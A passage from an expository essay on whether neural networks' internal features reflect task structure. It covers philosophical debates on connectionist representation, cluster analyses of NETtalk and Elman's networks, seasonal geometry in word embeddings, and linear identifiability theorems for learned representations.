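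William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon went further in 1991, arguing that some networks perform simple cognitive tasks without any features that could correspond to beliefs. Hinton's network, for example, has no particular place where it stores the fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt, because all its facts share the same hidden layers. Critics replied that such networks are too simple to model human thought, and that even they may contain something that corresponds to beliefs. A belief is a whole proposition, which matters more for the question about features. Williams and colleagues, following Chalmers, distinguish representing a property from representing a fact. A network might well have a feature for generation but no separate state for any fact about Colin.

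Andy Clark made a weaker claim than any of them. In classical cognitive science, a competence theory describes what someone who has mastered a task knows, such as the grammar of a language, and researchers then look for a process that applies this knowledge. Clark suggested that cluster analysis provides a counterpart to such a theory once a network has been trained. The researcher records the hidden activations for many inputs and groups the similar ones. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, vowels and consonants produce two characteristic patterns across all the hidden units. Such an analysis summarizes the distinctions in a layer, but by itself it shows only a correlation. The clusters may also already be present in the data, as the next section discusses.

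### Sameness of content in different networks

Researchers who claim that two networks have learned the same feature need a way to tell when two activation patterns have the same content. The philosopher Paul Churchland identified the content of a pattern with its position in activation space. On his account, patterns that lie close together have similar contents, and the arrangement of points determines the content of each pattern, as definitions do in other theories.

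Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that brains differ in how many neurons they have and in how those neurons connect. Networks differ in the same ways. There is no obvious way to match a position in a six-dimensional space to one in a twelve-dimensional space. Even two networks with six hidden units each may use them in a different order.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing the distances between points instead of their coordinates. Both networks receive the same inputs, and the researcher calculates the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network. If the pairs that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other, the two arrangements are similar. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the distance between two points is a single number in any space. In the following invented example, network A has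 two hidden units and network B has three.

| Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Father | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Son | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |

In network A, the father is 0.5 from each of the others, and the grandfather is 1.0 from the son. In network B, the corresponding distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Every distance in B is 0.6 times the distance in A, so the arrangements have the same shape although the coordinates have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell found strongly similar arrangements in networks with different structures trained on the same task. Churchland cited their work in his reply to Fodor and Lepore, and it does meet the objection about dimensions. Researchers now use more elaborate measures of similarity, which a later section covers.

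But Fodor and Lepore had also objected that similarity is not enough for meaning. A standard theory of meaning has to specify what a representation refers to and when a sentence is true. The distances in the example would fit the ground, first and second floors of a building equally well. We know that the points stand for three relatives only because we know which inputs produced them. Supporters of similarity-based accounts mostly reject some of the requirements of standard theories and hope to build an alternative. A match also does not show that the shared arrangement reflects task structure, for the same reason that finding nationality in two architectures did not.

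Francisco Calvo Garzón raised another difficulty in 2003. Two people thinking of their grandmothers know very different things about them, so their activation patterns will have few similarities. If everything a person knows helps to fix a concept's position, hardly any two people share a concept.

The same reasoning applies to one network before and after further training. If the content of a pattern depended on its exact distance from every other pattern, almost any new fact would change the content of every feature a little. The brothers' retraining step would then be true only because of how the theory defines sameness. A less demanding definition, which Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007, avoids this. It holds that the relations between clusters in activation space carry content, rather than the exact activations. A feature can then keep its content when activations shift slightly, as long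 as the clusters keep their arrangement, and two people's patterns for their grandmothers need not be the same point.

### Is the success of networks a miracle?

This leaves open whether the properties people find in networks are real features of the world or just useful names. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about unobservable things such as electrons. Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true and the things they mention did not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the argument to neural networks and then to explanations of them.

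Their argument about networks goes as follows.

1. A trained network has a role like that of a scientific theory, since it is a compact product of past data that predicts new cases.
2. Networks that generalise well are extremely successful at predicting new cases.
3. This success would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not at least approximately correspond to real entities and laws.
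4. So the representations probably refer to things in the world, and the computations are probably a useful guide to the structure of the task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised account of a network's behaviour, in terms of its own learned structures, its ur-explanation. Nobody can compare a researcher's proposed explanation with the ur-explanation directly. But they conclude that if the proposal accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations meet Harding's criteria under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the proposal were not close to the truth.

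The best objection is that we can explain the success of networks without appealing to miracles or task structure. Freiesleben describes a trained classifier as an approximation to the probability of each answer given the input, and such a model can use anything that predicts the answer. Some networks tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Others seem to recognise sweaters, for example, by typical textures that people don't use to recognise them. A network that uses snow will do well on new photographs as long as snow appears mostly with one of the two animals.

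The argument has a gap in its step from the data to the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that representations must correspond to entities and laws in the training data "(and thus in the natural world)". The snow and its correlation with the animals in the photographs are both part of the natural world, but the correlation depends on where people took the pictures, and a husky on grass is still a husky. So the argument gives good reason to think that a successful network's features are not all noise, but much less reason to think that they reflect the structure of the task rather than a regularity in the data.

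A defender could reply that the original argument relies on novel predictions, and that networks sometimes succeed well outside their first task. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of images to another task with little new data. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that such networks learn more than spurious features, since purely spurious ones would not help elsewhere. This is a good reply, but it concerns the features as a group. A layer can be useful for a new task even if half its features are not, and the new images may share some regularities with the training images. The argument is stronger the more the new cases differ from the training data, and it applies to a particular feature only if that feature contributes to the success.

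The argument about explanations also depends on how many of the explanations researchers propose are right. Suppose that one in twenty is right, and that right explanations have a 95 per cent chance of passing the tests while wrong ones have a 10 per cent chance. Out of 2,000 proposed explanations, 95 right ones and 190 wrong ones would pass, so only a third of those that passed would be right. These numbers are invented, but they show why passing a test is not enough unless wrong explanations rarely pass it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument neglected base rates, and they recommend a later version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the mistake.

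Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network's ur-explanation is unique. Williams and colleagues dispute the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They compare networks to living things, which biologists can study as organisms, systems of organs or interacting molecules, with no single correct level. When researchers break a network's activations into features, the number they find depends on choices such as the size of the list they allow. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. On that view, several decompositions can pass the no-miracles test. Unit 2 might appear in one as a single feature for generation and in another as separate features for grandparents, parents and children, and the success of one would not be evidence against the other.

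## Finding the same features in the data without the network

The clusters that Clark hoped would serve as a competence theory may exist in the training examples before training begins. Researchers can check this by running a similar analysis on the examples alone. If the same groups appear, the network has at least picked up a pattern in its data. Whether the pattern also belongs to the task depends on how the data came to contain it.

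### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained NETtalk to convert letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of a language. The network receives seven letters at a time and outputs the phoneme for the middle one. It needs the letters on either side to distinguish the "a" of "gave" from the "a" of "have". Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units.

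Hinton's network had a separate output unit for each person, whereas NETtalk's output units represent phonemes by their articulatory features, such as where in the mouth a speaker produces them and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The designers assigned 21 of the 26 output units to these features and punctuation, and the other five to stress and syllable boundaries.

After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, the network chose the right phoneme 95 per cent of the time. It chose correctly 78 per cent of the time on the child's next 439 words, which were not in the training set. If errors were independent, a network with 95 per cent phoneme accuracy would pronounce only about 77 per cent of five-letter words without a mistake.

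Sejnowski and Rosenberg did their cluster analysis on a network they had trained on the 1,000 most common English words. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound /k/. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. They then used a standard procedure to join nearby points into groups, and nearby groups into larger ones. The largest division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels grouped mostly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

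Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starts. The weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that had the same function, but the clusters formed the same hierarchy each time, apart from some details. The distinction between vowels and consonants therefore reappears across random starts in the activity of the whole layer, even though we can't find it by matching individual units.

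In *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, Verschure (1992) argued that the designers had put the distinction between vowels and consonants into the network themselves. He sorted the 51 phonemes of the output code into the two classes and counted how often each class used each articulatory feature. Only 8 of the 24 features occurred in both classes, and the overlap was always small. "Voiced", for example, described 21 consonants and one vowel. Verschure called the usual interpretation circular because the designers describe a task in symbols, translate the symbols into patterns of activity, train a network to produce those patterns, and then read the same symbols back from its hidden layer. In *Connectionist explanation*, he also argued that different random starts led to the same clusters because the target patterns were the same every time and forced every network into the same grouping.

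Verschure's count needs correcting because his 24 features are names, and several share an output unit. According to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's appendix, the unit for "labial" in a consonant is also the unit for the frontmost position in a vowel, and the other five position units also serve both classes. "Unvoiced" has no unit of its own. This leaves 17 units for describing speech sounds, and by Verschure's own classification nine of them occur in both classes, so the overlap is much larger than he reported. Two small groups of units still separate consonants from vowels almost perfectly.

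| Output units | Vowels that use them (of 17) | Consonants that use them (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the mouth (6 units) | 17 | 34 |
| Vowel height: high, medium, low | 17 | 1 |
| Manner: stop, nasal, fricative, affricative, glide, liquid | 1 | 33 |

Only one sound that Verschure classed as a consonant has a vowel height. It is a sound in "logic", which he took to be that of the "c". Its code differs from the code for the vowel in "bit" only by one extra position unit, so it is more likely to be the sound of the "i". If so, the three height units alone separate vowels from consonants without exception. The stress units, which Verschure did not count, also separate them, because the designers gave stress marks to the vowels and syllable markers to the other letters. His conclusion about the output code is therefore right, and the height and stress units support it better than the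 evidence he gave.

Verschure also objected to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's printed statement that NETtalk began without considerable "innate" knowledge in its input and output codes. The sentence continues "but with no knowledge specific for English", and the "but" makes sense only if "without" is a misprint for "with". In that case, they had already conceded much of his point.

English speakers produce vowels and consonants differently, and NETtalk's designers followed phoneticians in giving vowels a height and consonants a manner. The vowel and consonant clusters may well reflect the structure of the task. But NETtalk is poor evidence that training can discover such structure, since the designers supplied it in the output code for every example. The code doesn't explain why vowels are grouped by letter. It contains no letters, so that grouping must come from the input or from the way English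 pairs letters with sounds.

### Word classes from word order

A better test would use an input code that contains no classes. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a network to predict each next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. The network received its previous hidden activity as an extra input, which gave it a memory of what came before. Each word had its own input unit, so the code for one noun was no more similar to the code for another noun than to the code for a verb, as Elman explained in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). The trained network still represented nouns differently from verbs, animate nouns differently from inanimate ones, and humans differently from animals.

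Verschure's objection to NETtalk's output code does not apply here. But the sentences came from a small artificial grammar that specified which words could go where, so the classes were implicit in the word order. A simple statistic might be enough to recover the classes.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network similar to Elman's, with 150 hidden units, on his 29-word grammar. They averaged the hidden activity that followed each word and clustered the averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs poorly, and less well than in Elman's network. They improved considerably when the activity was averaged by the word the network had to predict instead of the word it had just received.

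Chater and Conkey then analysed the training sequence without the network. For each word, they calculated the probability of each possible next word, and clustered the words by these probabilities. For instance, if "cat" and "dog" are each followed by "sleeps" half the time and "sees" half the time, they will end up in the same cluster. The clusters were very similar to the first set from the network. Chater and Conkey concluded that the network was successfully sampling these next-word statistics, and that the structure of the data, not the kind of network, limited the quality of the clusters.

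The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Elman's better clusters, which came from the same grammar. His network also predicted more accurately, with an error of 0.05 against the true probabilities given the whole sentence so far, compared with 0.2 for Chater and Conkey's. They suggested that their use of one input unit per word might explain the difference, but by Elman's account he used the same scheme. It is more plausible that Elman's network retained information about more of the sentence, so its hidden layer contained more than the probabilities that follow from a single word. If so, the close match between network and statistic is partly due to the weakness of Chater and Conkey's network.

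Finch and Chater applied the same idea to ordinary English, according to Thornton (1994) in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. They collected a large body of text from electronic discussion groups, counted how often each common word appeared in the positions shortly before and after every other common word, and grouped words with similar counts. The groups corresponded closely to known grammatical and semantic classes, and some were better than Elman's. No experimenter had generated this text from a grammar, so none could have built the classes into it.

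Thornton had thought cluster analysis might connect a network's units and weights to concepts and rules. After Finch and Chater's work, he concluded that analyses like Elman's mainly describe the statistics of the network's training environment and reveal little about the network itself. He admitted that the evidence came from one domain and bore directly on one kind of network.

His conclusion is too strong, because a text contains far more statistics than any network learns. Thornton himself lists several variations on Finch and Chater's method, such as counting longer or shorter sequences, counting sequences with gaps, or replacing each word with the name of its class and counting again. Which of these patterns a network learns depends on the network as well as its environment.

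In another experiment, Chater and Conkey generated a stream of binary digits in which the first two of every three were random, and the third was 1 if exactly one of those two was 1. Knowing any single earlier digit does not help to predict the next one, so a table of pairs would show no pattern. But some of their networks reduced the average squared error on the third digit to about 0.1, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 0.5. Counts of three digits at a time would have revealed the rule. So when a feature of a network doesn't appear in a particular statistic, the analyst may have chosen the wrong statistic.

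### Which patterns a network learns first

In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published a theory of which patterns deep linear networks learn, and in what order. These are simple networks with hidden layers but no squeezing function, so each unit's activity is the weighted sum of its inputs. The hidden layers change how a linear network learns, because the weights in successive layers multiply, but they don't let it compute anything it couldn't compute without them.

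Suppose that a network with one hidden layer has to give the properties of four animals, each of which has its own input unit.

| | Canary | Robin | Goldfish | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has wings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has fins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This table contains all the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition breaks it into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the animals with a pattern over the properties. The singular value of a mode measures its strength. Here the singular values are √6, √2 and 0.

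The strongest mode has the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 over the animals and (2, 1, 1)/√6 over the properties. Multiplying these patterns together and scaling by √6 gives every animal a value of 1 for eyes and ½ for both wings and fins, which are the averages over all four animals. The second mode has the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 over the animals and (0, 1, −1)/√2 over the properties. It adds ½ to the wings of the canary and robin and subtracts ½ from their fins, and does the reverse for the two fish. Adding the two modes reproduces the table exactly, so the third contributes nothing.

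If the initial weights are small, the network learns the stronger mode first. Each mode behaves like a tiny network with one weight p into the hidden layer and one weight q out of it. Its strength at any moment is a = pq, its target is the singular value s, and its error is ½(s − pq)². Moving down the error changes p at the rate q(s − pq) and q at the rate p(s − pq). If p and q start out equal, the strength changes at the rate

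da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a mode's strength a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, where s is the mode's singular value, so a mode with a larger singular value grows faster. If both modes start with a strength of 0.01, the first reaches half its final value at time 1.12 and the second at 1.75, in units set by the learning rate. So for a while the network gives the right answer about eyes but hardly distinguishes birds from fish. NETtalk went through a similar stage, when it separated vowels from consonants but produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. The theory does not strictly cover NETtalk, because its units are not linear.

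The modes also determine each animal's position in the hidden layer's activation space. After training, the canary and robin share one point and the goldfish and salmon another, so a cluster analysis would separate the birds from the fish. Networks with different random starting weights spread this arrangement over their units differently, but the distances between the animals stay nearly the same. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found the same pattern when they compared their three networks.

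Suppose we replace the last two rows with "kept as a pet", which is true of the canary and goldfish, and "lives in the wild", which is true of the robin and salmon. The singular values are still √6, √2 and 0, but the second pattern over the animals becomes (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and the same network, trained the same way, will separate pets from wild animals instead of birds from fish. Anyone with the two tables could have predicted both results without training a network. Both distinctions are real, and which one the network represents depends on the properties someone chose to record, just as the absence of sex from Hinton's person units probably depended on the relations he chose to list.

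### Circles of months and curves of years

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, form more elaborate arrangements than two clusters. A model's activations for the names of the months form a circle in calendar order, and its activations for years form a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived both shapes from counts of which words occur near each other. They note that Saxe and his colleagues had already found that a linear network forms a circle when its artificial training data come from a repeating lattice.

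Their theory applies to word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model assigns to words on the basis of these counts. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j near each other. The score for the pair is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. In earlier work Karkada and others had shown that embedding models approximately learn the strongest eigenvectors of this table of scores. An eigenvector is a pattern that the table merely multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The embedding gives each word its entry in each of the strongest eigenvectors, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. The method is thus close to the one for the four animals, except that the table now compares words with other words.

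The crucial assumption is translation symmetry, which here means that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are. For example, January and March have the same score as June and August. A smaller example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. In this example, each season has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
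|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so the pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another, with the same eigenvalue. After scaling, winter has the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). These are four equally spaced points on a circle, in the order of the seasons. (A further eigenvector has the same value for every season, and disappears when one subtracts the average.)

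The same reasoning works for twelve months. Write C(d) for the score of two months that are d months apart, and let θ = 2π/12. Then

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(θj) = λ cos(θi),  where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(θd)

The terms with sines cancel because the score is the same forwards and backwards. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue λ. A month's values on the two waves give its position on a circle. Waves that repeat two or more times a year are also eigenvectors. In Wikipedia, the scores fall roughly exponentially with the time between two months. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for scores of this form, faster waves have smaller amplitudes. The faster waves add ripples to the circle that the slowest waves produce.

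Unlike months, years do not cycle back to the start, so the waves have to fit a stretch of time with two ends. They therefore don't complete a whole number of cycles, and the two strongest form an open curve. Adding waves of different frequencies can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read the date from the waves, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. A probe that accurately predicts the year of an event is therefore no evidence that the model has a separate timeline.

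Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, made from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They used the word counts to estimate how quickly the scores fall off, then compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. The waves' frequencies and relative sizes agreed well, but the predicted overall scale was usually wrong. They also recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, after prompts such as "In the year 1776". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. For the American states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, roughly as the theory predicted.

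The agreement with Gemma is harder to interpret than the agreement with the embeddings, because the derivation assumes a model that learns only from pairs of words, while Gemma also uses context. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they calculated the axes for their main comparison. But when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's circle becomes rounder from one layer to the next, which a table of pair counts doesn't explain.

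Some of the deviations have obvious causes. The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. In Gemma, 1735 resembles 1835 and 1935 because the model receives each digit separately. Gemma's strongest pattern for the states mainly picks out names that the model splits into two pieces, such as New York and West Virginia. Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of their maps. The kinks are a data regularity, while the other two patterns are artefacts of how Gemma breaks up text.

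### Taking the months out of the statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from counts of months near other months. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, as though months occurred together only by chance, and left all other scores unchanged. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their embeddings closely matched the erased scores.

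The months form a circle because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word peaks at some time of year, and that its frequency depends on how far the date is from that peak. Averaged over the year, the score for any pair of seasonal words then depends only on the distance between their peaks. The whole table therefore reflects the same circle, and each month's position on it comes from how often the month occurs near words like "ski". In a smaller test, ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

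If each word's embedding were as long as the vocabulary, the model could reproduce the erased scores as well. With only 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words, it has to keep the patterns that many words share. In the theory, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. A thousand such words make a million entries in the table, and only 144 of them are for pairs of months, so erasing those 144 hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors.

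This gives a partial answer to the retraining step in the Dreyfus argument. A new fact about one or two words will barely move a feature that summarises the behaviour of a thousand, but one more example can completely change a feature that depends on only a handful. However, the calculation finds the best embedding for a changed table and doesn't show what happens to a trained network when someone continues its training. Karkada and colleagues also made the change only for word embeddings, and they altered a table instead of deleting text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also have removed some of the evidence connecting months with other words. Experiments that retrain networks on altered data come closer to the case the Dreyfus brothers had in mind.

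### Statistics that reflect the world

Thornton called his conclusion worrying, but also offered a more favourable reading. He distinguished natural classes, whose boundaries show up in the world, from artificial ones with arbitrary boundaries. His example of an artificial class is the blue things that have been within six feet of someone singing "Amazing Grace". If natural classes are almost certainly rooted in statistical regularities, as he thought, then finding nouns and verbs in the statistics of English suggests that these classes exist outside the minds of the people who name them.

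The reanalyses undermine the claim that the network has gone beyond its data, or that it needed special abilities to find what a table of counts would have shown. But finding a feature in the data doesn't rule it out as task structure. If it did, almost no features would qualify, because most of what a network learns about its task has to come from the training examples, and a relation that left no trace in them would be very hard to learn.

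But a regularity can be natural and still not hold across the task, as with nationality in Hinton's family trees. To decide whether a regularity belongs to the task, we have to know why it is in the data, and we can't learn that from the counts alone. In the English Wikipedia, "ski" is associated with "December", but Australians ski in July and August, so in a large collection of Australian writing "ski" would probably move to the other side of the circle. The months would keep their order, since June comes between May and July in Australia too. The order of the months is therefore a much better candidate for task structure than the position of "ski", although both come from the same table of counts.

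## Theorems on whether behaviour fixes the representation

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three NETtalk networks had different weights but nearly the same clusters. We can analyse the training data to explain why those clusters were there to learn, but that doesn't show whether another network could pronounce English equally well with a quite different internal representation. For some kinds of network, mathematicians can address this question without training anything, by proving whether two networks with the same outputs must also have the same internal representation.

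In statistics, a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. Theorems about networks therefore use a weaker notion, identifiability up to a stated set of transformations, which means that a network's behaviour fixes its representation except for those transformations.

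### Two representations with the same scores

Many classifiers and language models share the same last step. The network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the context vector, which consists of the activations of the last hidden layer. Each possible output y has its own list of weights g(y), the output vector. The score of an output, also called its logit, is the dot product of the two lists, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

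p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all possible outputs y′

Suppose that f = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1), so that the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Now take the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second number of a context vector to the first. It turns f into (3, 2). The inverse transpose of A subtracts the first number of an output vector from the second, which turns g into (3, −2). The score is now 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5, as before. The same happens for any invertible matrix, because

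(Af)·((A⁻¹)ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = f·g

Changing every context vector and every output vector in this way leaves all the probabilities the same, but it changes the first unit's activation for this input from 1 to 3.

### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under certain conditions these are the only changes possible. Suppose that two networks choose among the same outputs, have M numbers in each context vector, and give every output the same probability for every input. Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for every input and output,

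f′(x) = A f(x)  and  g′(y) − g′(y₀) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀))

where y₀ is any fixed output. The second equation uses differences because adding the same vector to every output vector raises all the scores for an input equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The theorem requires diversity. In the version given by Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, at least one of the networks must meet two conditions:

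- The differences g(y) − g(y₀) span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 outputs.
- The context vectors also span all M dimensions.

The proof uses the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, so for any outputs a and b, log(p(a | x) / p(b | x)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). Suppose M is 2 and a network has three outputs, a, b and c, with the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then log(p(b | x) / p(a | x)) is the first number in the context vector f(x), and log(p(c | x) / p(a | x)) is the second. Any other network with the same probabilities has the same two log ratios, which are weighted sums of its own two activations. These two linear equations convert one network's activations into the other's. With M dimensions there are M equations.

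The proof also shows that the theorem is modest, because under these conditions the last hidden layer only recodes the log ratios of the output probabilities. Anything a linear probe can read from that layer is a weighted sum of those log ratios plus a constant, so linear probes can read the same quantities from any two networks with the same behaviour.

The result does not cover earlier layers, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe extending it to them as an open problem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. Hinton's network has a different output rule, but a similar argument would cover its last six hidden units, which feed 24 outputs. It would not cover the person units, so the generation unit could still vary. NETtalk would fail the diversity condition because its 26 output units can't span the 80 dimensions of its hidden layer. Language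 models meet this condition more easily. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its context vectors have at most a few thousand numbers.

### Which findings survive a linear map

If behaviour fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map, then it fixes only the findings that survive every such map.

| Finding | Does it survive? | Reason or example |
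|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read a property | Yes | Applying the inverse transpose of A to the probe's weights gives the same readings |
| A property occupies a subspace | Yes | Lines and planes through the origin become lines and planes through the origin |
| Two differences are parallel | Yes | If u − v is twice s − t, then A(u − v) is twice A(s − t) |
| One unit stands for a property | No | In the example, the first unit becomes the sum of both |
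| Two directions are at right angles | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart |
| Only a few units are active (sparsity) | No | (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) |

The outputs don't fix the distances between context vectors either, which affects cluster analysis. Suppose that the first number in a context vector represents nationality and the second represents generation, and that four people have the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). A cluster analysis will divide them by nationality first. If we multiply the second number in every context vector by 10 and divide the second number in every output vector by 10, the scores stay the same, but the analysis will now divide the people by generation first. The outputs alone would therefore not have guaranteed that the three NETtalk networks had the same hierarchy of clusters. A more likely cause is training from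 small random weights, which keeps the distances similar in the linear networks that Saxe and his colleagues studied.

The findings that still hold are facts about behaviour. For example, researchers often report that the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues showed that, under diversity, the differences are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. So either all networks with the same probabilities have parallel differences or none do. They proved a similar result for relations that act as matrices, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's later system.

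Without diversity, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose every context vector has 0 as its third number. The third numbers in the output vectors then never affect a score, and another network with the same probabilities could have any numbers there. "Easy" minus "easiest" might be parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" in the first two dimensions but not in all three. Yet researchers often find parallel differences in real models when they plot the directions of greatest variation. Large distortions of this kind would hide those parallels, so Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the output probabilities keeps the distortions small. Perhaps the models meet the diversity condition, or the architecture or training procedure tends to produce tidy representations.

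### Networks that are almost the same

The theorem requires two networks to assign exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained networks almost never do. Even ideal learners could not match real text exactly, because the exponential gives every output a nonzero probability, while some sequences never occur. So it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations.

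Researchers usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, it is the sum over outputs of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)), and researchers average this sum over the inputs. The divergence is zero only when p and p′ are equal. In standard training, reducing the error also reduces the KL divergence between the data and the network.

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from any linear map of each other. Their construction takes one network, rearranges its output vectors, and moves each group of context vectors along with the output it belongs to. A small invented case shows why this works. Two networks classify pictures of cats, dogs, ships and trucks, and the context vectors point in these directions:

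| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Each output vector points the same way as the pictures it labels but has length ρ. The right answer then scores ρ, two wrong answers score 0, and the third scores −ρ. Both networks always give the right answer the highest score and differ only in how they score the wrong ones. For a cat picture, network 1 gives the lowest score to "ship" and network 2 gives it to "truck". If ρ is 3, the right answer has a probability of 0.91 and the KL divergence between the networks is 0.13. If ρ is 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.0005. The divergence shrinks because it weights each disagreement about an answer by that answer's probability, which is almost zero for the wrong answers.

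The context vectors, however, have not moved. In network 1 the cat and ship vectors are opposite, and in network 2 they are at right angles. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. The mismatch also affects probes. Suppose someone took the cat and truck pictures at night and the others by day. A straight line separates night from day in network 1, but not in network 2, where the two night vectors are opposite each other and so are the two day vectors.

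Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect in simulated pairs using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two representations are linear maps of each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. As they increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001. They also proved that two networks can each get arbitrarily close to a perfect score on training data with one label per input and still differ in this way.

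This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Two of the paper's trained image classifiers had some clusters in a different order, despite similar errors on test pictures. But the KL divergence between the two was 1.13, so their probabilities weren't nearly identical.

### A stricter measure of closeness

One remedy is to count disagreements about unlikely outputs in full. Nielsen and colleagues did this in the 2025 paper with a distance based on how log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If two networks are within ε of each other by this distance, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation and a difference of 1 means no linear similarity. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

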